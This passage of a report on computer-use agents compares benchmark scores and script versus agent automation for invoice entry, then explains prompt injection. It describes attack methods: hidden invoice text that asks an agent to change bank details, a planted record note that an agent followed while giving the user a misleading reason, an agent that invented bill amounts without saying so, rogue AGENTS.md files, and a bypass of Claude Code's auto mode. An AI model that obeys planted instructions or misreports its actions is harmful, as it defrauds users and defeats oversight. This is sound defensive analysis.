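Snorkel AI, a data company that helped create the benchmark, and XLANG are the only organizations in this table that tested other companies' models. Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* defines binary completion as strict success, the standard XLANG used in June. Its score of 31.4 percent for Claude Opus 5, about one and a half times Claude Opus 4.8's score, is therefore the best available measure of progress between the two models.

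Partial scores need a table of their own, as they measure something else:

| Model | Partial score | Run by | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | XLANG | June version, batched actions, 500 steps |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | Google | August version, offline tasks, best of three runs, 500 steps |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | The benchmark's authors | August version, offline tasks, official settings |
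| Claude Opus 5 | 70.6% | Anthropic | Average of five runs, 500 steps |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | OpenAI | August version, offline tasks, best result at any effort setting |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | Anthropic | August version with modified tasks and grading, 500 steps |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, which doesn't give a step limit. Its near match with the 72.4 percent that people scored on the first OSWorld is a coincidence, because Astra's figure is the average share of checks it passed on long tasks, while the human figure is the share of short tasks that people finished.

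Astra's clearest improvement was in speed. In OpenAI's simulation of response times, it needed about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7 percent. A person typically takes 1.6 hours but finishes the task, which Astra does not always do. Astra is also much better at finding small controls. It scored 92.7 percent on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 60.8 percent for XLANG's largest model of 2025, which supports XLANG's view that clicking is no longer the main difficulty.

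Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest score in both tables, but its lead may come from changes Anthropic made to some of the tasks and their grading for that run. In Anthropic's table, as reproduced by Tabbit, the older Claude Opus 5 scored 75.4 percent and Claude Fable 5 scored 72.9 percent, up from the 70.6 and 66.1 percent Anthropic had reported earlier. If the changes also raised Fable 5.1's score by five to seven points, it would be roughly level with Astra without them.

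The newest models have no published OSWorld 2.0 score. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month, but neither appeared in Steel.dev's list in late November. OpenAI promises better computer use in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) compares Fable 5.2's results on related tests with those of other models. On the Remote Labor Index, made up of real jobs of the kind companies give to freelancers, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, up from 17.9 percent for Fable 5.1. On AutomationBench, which covers business workflows and is probably the closest of these tests to invoice entry, it scored 51.4 percent, up from 31.4 percent for Fable 5.1. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did slightly better, at 53.9 percent. Anthropic made all these measurements itself. Still, with gains of 20 points or more in two months,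 the OSWorld 2.0 scores above are probably already out of date.

### When the checker is wrong

An agent can also get a low score because the benchmark graded it incorrectly. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models from different companies reviewed each run's screenshots, actions and written reasoning. Two groups of people then reviewed every run the models disagreed on and 30 they agreed on.

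They found that 23 of the 150 verdicts, or 15.3 percent, were wrong. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 22 percent. In 16 of the 23 cases, the agent had done what the task asked. In one of these, the checker rejected a correct list of the five single-book recommendations among a forum's top posts. In the other seven cases, the task was impossible. One OSWorld task, for example, asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery. Another five runs were unclear.

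The error rate varied a lot between benchmarks. It was 10 out of 57 for OSWorld-Verified, despite the corrections, and zero out of 24 for WorkArena, which checks records in a business system. An accounting program keeps similar records, so a benchmark for invoices might be easier to score reliably than one for web searches.

If the OSWorld-Verified rate applied to Claude Fable 5, about 2.5 of the 14 percentage points it lost would not be due to its own mistakes. The real share may be higher, because a strong agent makes fewer mistakes, so impossible tasks account for more of its failures. At some point, further gains in score mostly measure how well an agent satisfies faulty checkers.

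But the audit isn't enough to correct a score, because Dong and colleagues looked only at failures and did not test how often a benchmark passes a run that it should have failed. Such false successes do occur, since an agent can produce a result that satisfies the checks but isn't what the user asked for. If passes were wrong as often as failures, an agent that passes most of its tasks could have more false successes than false failures, which would make its score too high.

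The audit included no runs from OSWorld 2.0, where strict completion is especially sensitive to faulty checks. Suppose each check wrongly rejects correct work just 0.5 percent of the time, independently of the others. With 27 checks, a perfect run would fail at least one of them about 13 percent of the time:

1 − 0.995^27 ≈ 0.13

The partial score would fall by only half a point. XLANG looked for errors in both directions when it built the tasks, so the true rate may be lower. Still, some of the gap between the two measures could come from the checks themselves.

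Among the 122 genuine failures, poor planning and not noticing or verifying results were more common than clicking the wrong thing. This diagnosis is much the same as XLANG's, although most of these runs were on older, shorter tasks.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Benchmarks can only include tasks that are easy to grade. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give this as one reason why high scores have not had a matching effect on the economy. They add that benchmarks often compare new models with old ones instead of with people, and that companies sometimes train models specifically to do well on them.

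Epoch AI, where all three work, therefore tested models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing a graphic, planning a research project or drafting a short article. It judged the results by the standard it expects of human work. The models had to gather the background and choose their tools, as an employee would. In the first round, in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, satisfying 65 percent of the grading criteria on average. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) answered "not yet" to the question of whether AI could automate Epoch.

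Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with the newest models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent on the hand-graded criteria, 17 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, even though the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level in analysing a data centre.

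In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is another reason not to rely on a model to check an agent's work.

As in OSWorld 2.0, models satisfy most of the criteria but still fall short of finished work. The two tests don't measure quite the same thing, though. Epoch's tasks depend heavily on taste and judgement, so someone who can operate a computer may still fail them. Entering an invoice, which has a right answer, requires much less judgement than planning a research project. Epoch's sample is also small, with a handful of tasks and one employer, who has high standards.

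### Largely solved, or far from it

OpenAI makes the strongest claims for current agents. It calls GPT-6 Astra "the world's best computer use model" and, according to Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026), presented it as the start of a time when people no longer have to click or type unless they want to. Results on short tasks lend this some support. An agent that scores 86 percent on OSWorld-Verified can operate most ordinary programs, which no agent could do two years earlier.

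Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work and had early access to Claude Fable 5.2, makes a more qualified claim. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he judges the model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. He writes that it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors that are easy to describe. He also points out that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

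XLANG takes the opposite view of professional work, and wrote in June that agents were "still far from" solving it. At the time, the best model completed a fifth of the tasks, and the best result since then on unmodified tasks is about a third. The fast rise in scores on the first OSWorld and the jump in Fable 5.2's results on freelance jobs both suggest that scores will improve soon. But Epoch's November test, which did include Fable 5.2, is a reason not to assume that the remaining errors are minor.

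Much of the disagreement is about what counts as computer use. Agents can largely operate programs, but they cannot yet complete long jobs dependably enough for people to use the results unchecked. A lot of office work falls in between, because an employer can split it into short tasks and check each result. This work is most likely to meet Wornow and colleagues' test that an agent should save more than its errors cost to correct.

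## Scripts and agents compared on the same tasks

A script can often do the short, repeated tasks that best suit today's agents. In two studies that compared them on the same jobs, the script was faster and more accurate. The agent took far less time to set up. The better choice therefore depends largely on how many items must be processed, how often the screens change and how serious a mistake would be.

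### UiPath and Claude on three practice tasks

Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad (2025), in *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?*, compared scripts built in UiPath with Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's test version of computer use. They took three tasks from a website where RPA developers practise. The first is to copy employee data from a spreadsheet into a web form whose fields move each round. The second is to watch a fictional share price and tell the user when it drops below $70. The third is to read four invoices in two layouts and write their details to a file.

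| Task | Successful runs, script | Successful runs, agent | Average time, script | Average time, agent | Set-up time, script | Set-up time, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form entry | 10 of 10 | 0 of 1 | 139.8 s | – | 40 min | – |
| Share price | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 53.9 s | 109.8 s | 38 min | 10 min |
| Invoices | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 20 s | 202.8 s | 240 min | 15 min |

The agent attempted the form only once because its software froze partway through. On the invoices, it took ten times as long as the script. It sometimes opened LibreOffice for no reason, and those runs typically failed. With so few runs, the difference between six successes and ten could be due to chance (p = 0.087), but the differences in speed are too large to be explained that way.

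The set-up times should be read with more caution. Průcha and colleagues measured set-up time up to the first successful run. After that, the script worked every time but the agent failed four runs in ten, so 15 minutes of prompting did not produce an automation a company could rely on. One developer built each automation once, and on the invoice task spent about an hour learning to use text recognition and another hour correcting a formatting mistake. It is unclear from the paper whether the 240 minutes include that time.

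The agent also received step-by-step instructions rather than only a goal, because simple prompts had led to frequent freezes. For the share price, these were five numbered lines that began with opening Firefox. For the invoices, Claude itself rewrote the prompt as a detailed procedure, and the researchers cut the task to the first page of the table. The experiment therefore measured how well an agent follows written steps on a shortened task, and gives little evidence of how well it would have worked out the steps itself.

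The best models released since Claude Sonnet 4 complete about twice as many of OSWorld-Verified's tasks as it does. A current model would probably read the four invoices more reliably. The agent would still have to call the model between actions, so the script would probably keep much of its lead in speed.

### Medical reports from a laboratory portal

Schulz and colleagues compared a script and an agent on a real job. A breast specialist in Brazil needed mammography and ultrasound reports from a laboratory's website, which had no link to the doctor's own system. The script and the agent each had to log in, search for 69 patients, download the right reports from 2024 and 2025, and skip duplicates and letters with similar names. Both did this twice, a week apart.

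| Measure, both rounds together | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions to download or skip | 98.90% | 96.49% |
| Reports missed, out of 142 | 0 | 5 |
| Unwanted downloads | 5 | 11 |
| Change in accuracy between rounds | 0.44 points | 3.51 points |
| Time per patient | 16.07 s | 207.21 s |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

At these speeds, one round takes the script less than 20 minutes and the agent about four hours.

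The errors also differed in kind. The script's unwanted downloads came from a single fault, in which it sometimes read the wrong part of the page, and they stopped once the researchers corrected it. The agent missed five reports in the first round and none in the second, with the same patients and the same criteria, and nobody found out why. A developer can fix the first kind of error once. The second kind calls for checking every run. (The paper also gives both programs a perfect score for downloading every patient's reports, which is hard to reconcile with the five that the agent missed.)

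The study supports only limited conclusions about agents in general. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and older model. Ordinary code, much of it shared with the script, handled the date filter, the capture of each PDF and the check for duplicates. This made the agent a combined design, and one that used the same model for those steps too might have done worse. The portal's layout also never changed, so the study didn't test adaptability, which is the main argument for using an agent.

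### When the screens change

The moving form fields in the first study are a small test of adaptability. The script passed all ten runs, and the agent put data in the right fields until its software froze. But a moved field is easy to handle for a script that finds fields by name. A renamed field or an extra dialog is harder.

In *SKILL.nb*, El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026) tested how three systems handled real updates to GitLab, a website for managing software projects. They used 180 tasks and versions 15.7, 16.11 and 18.9 of the site. Each system first worked on the oldest version and saved what it had learned. The researchers then moved each system to the newer versions, once with its saved material and once without.

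| System | Tasks completed on GitLab 18.9, starting fresh | With material saved on 15.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 48.9% | 34.4% |
| ReasoningBank | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| SKILL.nb | 61.1% | 61.7% |

The first two systems save their experience as text for the model to read. That text often contained details of the old pages, such as button identifiers, and the agents did worse with it than without it. Old instructions can mislead an agent much as they break a script. SKILL.nb saves code as well as text, but it checks the page before and after each step and stops relying on the code when a check fails. When they started fresh, all three systems did better on the newer versions, so the updates themselves did not make the site harder for agents.

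Other software shows the same pattern over longer periods. In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) gave two models 255 tasks in successive releases of six desktop programs. Both models did better with the newest release than with the oldest in every program. In the mapping program QGIS, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 33 to 65 percent, partly because later releases had clearer descriptions and single commands for jobs that used to take many. The agents worked through programming interfaces and had three attempts at each task, so the result may not hold for agents that click through a graphical interface.

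Changes on the screen can affect agents too. *OpenApps* (2025) describes more than 10,000 runs on altered versions of six simple applications, such as a calendar and a messenger. For many agents, success on a task could vary by more than 50 percent from one version to another. One small model averaged 63 percent success on one version and 4 percent on another.

None of these experiments included a hand-coded script. A fair test would run one alongside an agent before and after the same update, and count the hours spent on repairs. Judging by the GitLab results, an agent starting fresh would probably do better than a script nobody had repaired. How it would compare with a regularly updated script depends on cost.

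### How many items it takes to pay for a script

The two direct comparisons can supply a rough calculation. On the invoice task, the agent saved 225 minutes of development. At an assumed $60 an hour, that is worth $225. In the laboratory study, the agent cost $0.157 more per report. If both figures applied to one job, the agent would use up its head start after

225 / 0.157 ≈ 1,430 items

This calculation combines two studies with different tasks, models and developers, so it illustrates the method and should not be used as a forecast. Other reasonable inputs would change the result considerably. If the script's developer already knew text recognition and made no formatting mistake, the saving might be only 105 minutes, and the script would break even after about 670 items. The invoice agent cost about $0.28 for four invoices, or $0.07 each. At that rate, a script that costs almost nothing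 to run would break even after about 3,200 invoices.

Repairs and errors belong in the calculation too:

n* = (D + R) / (c + e × L)

D is the extra cost of developing the script, and R is the extra cost of repairing it. The agent's extra running cost per item is c, the number of extra errors it makes per item is e, and the cost of correcting one error is L. In the laboratory study, the agent made 11 more errors than the script over 142 reports, so e is about 0.077. Suppose an employee needs five minutes to correct an error, which costs $5, and the script needs one two-hour repair, which costs $120.

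| Costs included | Items before the script becomes cheaper |
|---|---|
| Development and running | 225 / 0.157 ≈ 1,430 |
| Development, running and one repair | 345 / 0.157 ≈ 2,200 |
| Development, running, one repair and correction of errors | 345 / 0.544 ≈ 630 |

Correcting the agent's errors costs more than running it. The correction cost is the figure most likely to have changed since, because newer models make fewer mistakes.

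If the script needs regular repairs, a business with few invoices may never reach break-even. With one hour of upkeep a month, at $60, the agent remains cheaper below about 380 invoices a month (60 / 0.157), or below about 110 once the cost of errors is included. On these assumptions, a firm that receives 80 invoices a month would save nothing by commissioning a script.

The one-hour figure is a guess, and good data on upkeep are scarce. *Beyond LLM-based test automation* (2026) estimates that staff would spend 4 to 12 hours a month maintaining a script that repairs its own selectors, and at most 2 maintaining a browser agent. It still finds the script cheaper, because the agent's model would cost an estimated $1,350 to $2,160 a month. These estimates are for software testing, and the paper promotes the self-repairing script as a product.

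The formula also doesn't account for how errors cluster or how much each one costs. The script's errors can come in runs, as they did after Acme changed its layout. At the company where a wrongly processed invoice could cost tens of thousands of dollars, a single mistake by either system would outweigh all the other terms.

### How people and agents do the same work

Agents mostly write programs, even when they could click through the screen the way a person does when entering invoices by hand. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) hired 48 people and set up four agents to do the same 16 tasks, which covered data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The researchers recorded every action and grouped the actions into comparable steps.

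People and agents shared 83 percent of their high-level steps, almost always in the same order, but they carried out those steps very differently. People moved among Excel, PowerPoint, design tools and other applications, while the agents used code 93.8 percent of the time. The agents drew logos and built slides in code, without looking at the page as a designer would.

On tasks that both agents and people completed, the agents took 88.3 percent less time. Two versions of one agent cost $0.94 and $2.39 per task, compared with $24.79 for a person. But the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 percent lower. One agent could not read scanned bills, so it made up plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. In the invoice job, this would be worse than a failed run, because the accounts would look complete. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones read images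 far better, so the success rates are out of date. But newer agents may still hide it when they cannot read something.

Dividing the steps of a task between a person and an agent helped. One agent got stuck looking for the files it had to analyse. When a person collected them first, the agent finished the analysis correctly, and the job took 68.7 percent less time than the person needed alone. People who used AI for single steps worked 24.3 percent faster than those without it, but people who had it do the whole task were 17.7 percent slower, partly because they had to check and repair its work. The slower group may also have known less about the task to begin with, which could explain some of the delay.

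The researchers suggest dividing work by how easily a program can do it. Cleaning a spreadsheet is easy to program, so an agent should do it in code. Designing a logo in code is possible but awkward. Reading a photographed bill depends on vision, and no fixed set of instructions guarantees the right answer. Most office jobs mix these kinds of steps, so it makes sense to combine scripts with agents.

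### Scripts that call a model, and agents that call scripts

The smallest change to the invoice robot is to use a model for the reading in line 5 and leave the rest of the script unchanged. Acme's new layout no longer matters much, and the company pays for one model call per invoice instead of one for every few clicks. The order of the steps stays fixed, which limits what hostile text in an invoice can make the software do. This design does not help with an unexpected dialog, because the model has no access to the screen.

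An agent can also choose the order of work and leave the exact operations to fixed code, as the laboratory agent did when it called a tool to save each PDF. To measure how much better tools help, Wu and colleagues built software that turns a program's functions into short commands with clear descriptions, and tested it on 368 tasks. DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 68.5 percent of the tasks with the programs' own programming interfaces and 72.3 percent with the new commands, which used about 73 percent fewer tokens. When the researchers combined commands into larger ones that matched whole goals, the rate rose to 74.5 percent.

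A recording can serve as such a tool. *GPA* (Zhao, Liew and colleagues, 2026) describes a Salesforce system that learns a procedure from one demonstration. While a person does the task, GPA takes a screenshot at each action and notes which text and icons surround the control. Afterwards, a language model labels the steps and picks out the values that will vary, such as an invoice number. When GPA replays the procedure, it uses only small models on the user's computer.

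GPA finds a control by the positions of the items around it. Suppose that in the demonstration the label "Total" was 200 pixels to the left of "Save" and 40 above it. If the window is now one and a half times as large, "Total" should be 300 pixels to the left and 60 above. GPA tries many combinations of position and scale, and scores each by how well the surrounding items match their predicted positions. It clicks only if the best match is good enough. Otherwise it waits a second and tries again, and after several attempts it stops with an error.

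In a pilot with 16 tasks, including expense claims and forms in business software, GPA succeeded every time and took 34 seconds on average. Gemini 3 Pro, given a written description of the same demonstration, succeeded 89 percent of the time and took 329 seconds. The comparison favours GPA, since every task repeated a demonstration it had just been shown, and the developers chose the tasks. GPA makes no decisions. It can pick a date from a calendar only if the date is the same as in the recording, because any other date might need a different number of clicks. Zhao and colleagues therefore let other agents decide what to do and call GPA to do the clicking.

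### Agents that write scripts for next time

An agent that enters invoices every morning works out the same procedure each time. Several systems instead have the agent work out the procedure once and save it as code. In ProAgent, an early example from 2023, a language model built an automated workflow from a person's instructions.

*AutoRPA* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns an agent's successful run into a function. Actions such as "click item 2" depend on the details of that run, so one model rewrites each action as a search, for example for an editable field labelled "password". Another model then builds a function with conditions and loops. The system tests the function on the tasks it has already seen. If the function fails, the agent takes over from that point, and the system uses the agent's solution in the next version. The finished functions used 82 to 96 percent fewer tokens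 than the agent.

In *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the saved script makes small calls to a model to find a button from a description or check whether a menu is open. In one task, the user wanted a blue background on every slide, but the first script changed only one. A model that judged the result detected the error, and another model rewrote the script to edit all the slides directly in the file.

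They tested the method on 361 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, with three runs of each:

| Model | Average success, agent | Average success, saved script | Success in all three runs, agent | Success in all three runs, saved script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 55.9% | 53.6% | 34.6% | 50.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.1% | 72.9% | 68.4% | 72.0% |

The scripts were no better on an average run, but they were more consistent. With Claude Opus 5, a run of the script cost about one cent and the agent about $2.09. For a script that costs C to build, the number of runs needed to recover the cost is

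n* = C / (cost of an agent's run − cost of a script's run)

Across two benchmarks and both models, this came to between 3 and 27 runs, far below the 1,430 items in the earlier example. The number was lower because a model wrote the script instead of a developer at $60 an hour, and because these agents were expensive to run. If the result holds in ordinary offices, the work of writing a script will no longer be the main reason to prefer an agent.

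It may not hold everywhere. Most of these scripts were run on the same task they came from. When Suh and colleagues built scripts from variations of a task and ran them on the original, 55 percent worked in all three runs if the variation had different details, and 60 percent if it had a different starting screen. On the long tasks of OSWorld 2.0, scripts averaged 970 lines and fully completed 17 percent of the tasks, compared with 28 percent for the agent. The scripts had to recompute values that an agent reads from the screen when it needs them, and often got them wrong.

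### Handing the exceptions to an agent

The invoice robot moves anything it cannot process to the "Needs review" folder. An agent could process the invoices in that folder, so the company would pay for the agent only on the unusual ones.

SKILL.nb does something similar within each step. It stores code, written instructions and a short statement of the step's purpose. If the code fails its check, the agent follows the instructions, and if those fail too, it works from the purpose alone. The full system completed 38.4 percent of 258 hard web tasks, compared with 31.0 percent with code alone, 33.3 percent with text alone and 32.6 percent without the checks. The differences are modest but suggest that the code, the text and the checks each contribute.

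This design works only if the software detects the exception. The renamed "Save" button raises an error, so the agent would take over. The pre-tax amount that the robot took for the total would raise no error, so that invoice would never reach the agent. Suh and colleagues had a small model check each step before it ran. They started scripts from unexpected screens, which gave 24 steps that the checker should have stopped. One model missed 17 of them. Another missed 6, but it also interrupted between 9 and 25 percent of runs that were going well. A company can tune such a checker to miss fewer bad steps, but someone would then have more false alarms to review.

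### What RPA vendors now offer

RPA vendors have added agents to their products and kept the scripts. Microsoft advises customers to keep classic RPA for stable interfaces and to use computer-use agents where screens change often, no API exists or the decisions are more complex. According to UiPath's *what Screen Agent’s #1 OSWorld ranking means for UI automation*, its Screen Agent has a planner that turns a request into a sequence of actions and a second component that finds the exact point to click. Both vendors profit from selling both kinds of automation, but their advice is consistent with the experiments.

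A buyer should still ask for test runs. When a panel at a global bank scored ten agent platforms on nine abilities, mostly from demonstrations, the scores for one ability almost always rose and fell with the others. Ali and colleagues conclude that the panel partly measured how good each presentation was.

### Which tasks suit which design

| Feature of the task | Design it favours |
|---|---|
| Thousands of similar items on screens that rarely change | Script |
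| A few items, or a job that will not recur | Agent |
| Fixed steps, but input that varies in layout or wording | Script that calls a model to read the input |
| Known operations in an order that depends on the case | Agent that calls fixed scripts |
| A short job that recurs often, with nobody to write the script | Agent that writes a script for reuse |
| Mostly routine cases, with exceptions that software can detect | Script that hands exceptions to an agent |
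| A long job that depends on many values read along the way | Agent, with a person checking the result |

The cost of an error can matter more than anything in these rows. If an error would be expensive and hard to spot, the company needs an independent check whichever design it picks, such as comparing each bill with its PDF.

For the small company processing supplier invoices, the best choice depends mostly on volume. At 80 invoices a month, an agent with a person checking the bills is probably cheapest, and it needs no developer. At 2,000 a month, the company should use a script for the typing and saving and a model to read the PDFs. An agent or a clerk can handle the credit notes, the unknown suppliers and the invoices whose tax and pre-tax amount do not add up to the total.

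## Hostile instructions in what an agent reads

Anyone who knows a company's email address can send it an invoice. The invoice script copies four pieces of text from the page and ignores the rest. An agent reads the whole page to decide what to do next, so whoever wrote the page could influence that decision. Prompt injection is an attack that exploits this by placing instructions in content an agent reads, so that the agent follows the attacker instead of the user.

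### One invoice, copied and interpreted

Suppose an attacker sends the company a PDF that looks like an invoice from Acme. Below the total, the attacker has added a message to AI agents in type too pale for a person to notice, claiming that Acme has changed banks and asking them to update the account number in Acme's supplier record.

The script never reads the pale sentence. If the attacker put it where the total should be, the script couldn't compare it with 5,000 and would move the message to "Needs review".

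The agent might treat the sentence as part of the job, open Acme's record and change the account number. This would not break the user's instructions, which were not to add suppliers or pay anything. The company would lose the money later, when an employee pays a genuine bill from Acme and the payment goes to the attacker.

The attacker controls part of the observation o_t. The script branches on only a few values in o_t and can take only the actions its author wrote. Any word in o_t can affect which action the agent chooses, and the agent can choose any action the harness will carry out.

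### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which the harness fills with the developer's rules, the user's goal, the record of earlier actions and the text of the invoice. Markers show where each part begins and where it came from, but the markers are tokens too. The model learns in training to give the parts different weight, but nothing in its construction stops a sentence in the invoice from affecting the next action the way a sentence from the user would.

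According to a SuperAlign article on Claude Opus 4.6, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that prompt injection may never be fully solved inside the model because current designs cannot reliably separate data from instructions.

SQL injection exploits a similar weakness. An attacker types part of a database command into a form, and a careless program pastes it into a command of its own. The standard repair is to send the command and the values separately, so that the database never interprets a value as a command. This works because a database language has a fixed grammar, whereas English has no fixed boundary between commands and information. For example, "Acme's new account number is as follows" is a statement, yet a diligent clerk would treat it as a request.

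An agent also can't ignore every instruction it finds in the material it reads, because many are legitimate. The expense claim required the agent to follow a guideline it found in a word processor and to act on an email that arrived midway. An invoice marked "replaces A-1092" also contains an implied instruction. The agent has to judge whether the writer has the authority to give the instruction, which is hard to do when a forgery is well made.

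Scripts are also vulnerable to hostile input. If the builder pastes invoice text into a database command, the script is open to SQL injection. If it exports supplier names to a spreadsheet, a name written as a formula may run when someone opens the file. A malicious PDF can exploit a flaw in the program that reads it, and a thief who steals the robot's password can do whatever the robot could. Plain fraud also works, because none of the seven steps checks whether the company ordered anything from Acme. An agent that does the same job faces most of these attacks as well as prompt injection.

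### Where hostile text gets in

Attackers can use almost anything that reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* lists emails, web pages, uploaded files, code repositories and the responses of tools. Some other routes are less obvious:

| Route | Who can write there | Why it is hard to guard |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | The site's owner, advertisers, anyone who can post a comment | The agent may open pages the user has never seen |
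| Email | Anyone with the address | The attacker doesn't have to wait for the agent to visit a site |
| Document | Whoever made or edited the file | The text can be invisible to a person |
| Screen image | Anyone whose words appear on the screen | A filter that checks only text may miss words in a picture |
| Tool description | The tool's developer | The model reads it next to rules it should trust |
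| Project instruction file | Anyone who can add a file to the folder | Agents are supposed to follow it |
| Stored memory | The agent, copying from any other source | The text returns in later tasks, perhaps without its origin |

Anthropic treats every web page as a possible route for an attack on a browsing agent, including pages that appear in legitimate search results. Email lets an attacker reach many people, because one message sent to a thousand inboxes can work on every vulnerable agent that summarises it. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the recipients.

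An agent that works from screenshots can encounter hostile text without opening anything. If a stranger's chat message pops up while the agent is entering a bill, the next screenshot will include it.

A tool description is the short text that explains to a model what a tool does and when to use it. If the company adds a currency converter from an unknown developer, that developer's text reaches the model before the agent reads any invoices. An attack can also persist through the agent's memory. An agent that saves "Acme's bills never need a draft" after reading a hostile invoice in March may still act on that note in June, when nobody remembers the invoice.

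Hostile instructions can also come from other agents, which is a newer route. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which an agent with a browsing task could find a simulated message board filled with improper requests, such as disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the requests in 52 percent of runs, while GPT-6 Astra sometimes used the board but never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52 percent figure does not estimate how often it happens in ordinary use.

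### Three cases from 2026

The case closest to the invoice comes from Reco, a security company that tested Claude Fable 5 as a sales assistant on Salesforce's agent platform. Reco planted a note in a customer record, disguised as an internal company notice, that requested information about an unrelated customer. The agent's standing instructions told it to treat the contents of records as data, never to follow instructions found there, and to report any it noticed. The agent ran the query anyway and told the user it was checking for an existing deal.

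This failure shows that an explicit rule against following planted instructions may not be enough when the planted request resembles ordinary work. It is a single case that a security vendor chose to publish, so it isn't evidence of how often the model fails.

Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within about ten days in July. One attack poisoned an agent's memory. In another, Manifold Security found that any other extension in the user's browser could make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Claude for Chrome ran certain built-in tasks only after a click, but it did not check that the click came from the user. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, and critical for users who let the agent act without asking.

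The forged click exploited a fault in ordinary software, of a kind developers know how to fix. It was not prompt injection in the strict sense, since it did not depend on the model following hostile text. Even a model that never followed such text would have been exposed. But the result was the same as in prompt injection, because an outsider's request reached the agent as if the user had made it.

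The October case concerned AGENTS.md, a file that developers put in a project's folder to tell coding agents how to work on it, for example which tests to run. *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that agents read whatever such a file contains, and that a rogue file led them to run malware. Teaching agents to ignore instructions in files would help little here, because following this file is part of their job. The agent, or someone else, has to establish who put the file there.

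### Training and ranking

AI companies train their models on attacks. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, which learned through self-play and was rewarded for successful attacks. OpenAI uses it to generate attacks on a model in training, and the model learns to resist them while still completing the user's task. Completing the task matters as much as resisting the attacks, because a model that avoided hostile email by refusing to read any email would be useless.

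In OpenAI's own tests with hostile content, 3.77 percent of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21 percent against GPT-6 Astra, about an 18-fold drop. On a separate collection of attacks written by people, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27.0 to 8.5 percent, or about threefold. The two measures are not the same, but the gap between the improvements is wide enough to suggest that the training helps most against the attacker the model trained with, and that a new kind of attack is more likely to succeed than the in-house figure implies.

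Another defence has the model rank instructions by their source. The model maker's rules come first, then the developer's, then the user's, and text from tools and documents has no authority of its own. Training can make this ranking very reliable when the user is the attacker. TechRepublic reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, but on 3.77 percent of indirect attacks, which arrive in material from tools.

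That difference makes sense because a direct attack contradicts a rule the model has just read, while a planted request need not contradict anything. The false invoice, for example, contained a request for a change the user never mentioned. A planted request can also look like a fact the agent needs for its task. In Reco's test, the model failed to apply the ranking even though it was written out in the agent's instructions.

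### Checking what comes in and what goes out

A developer can also run separate models, called classifiers, alongside the agent. A content classifier checks what a tool returns before the agent acts on it, and would ideally flag the pale sentence in the invoice. An action classifier checks each action before the agent takes it, and would ideally block the change to Acme's account number. When both are used, an attack has to get past both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 calls the content classifiers "probes" and the combination of both kinds "auto mode".

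Layered defenses help most when the layers fail for different reasons. Suppose a content classifier and an action classifier each miss one attack in ten. If their misses are independent, only one attack in a hundred gets past both. But the same attacks, such as those disguised as routine bookkeeping, might fool both classifiers, and then the combined miss rate could be close to one in ten.

An outside researcher, Johann Rehberger, has already defeated auto mode, which is now the default in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Willison (2026) describes the attack in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* and considers Rehberger one of the most credible researchers in the field. Rehberger reports that the attack works 80 percent of the time. The agent ran code that looked harmless without noticing that it would also run a file supplied by the attacker. In a few cases, auto mode hindered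 the agent's own attempts to stop the harmful code.

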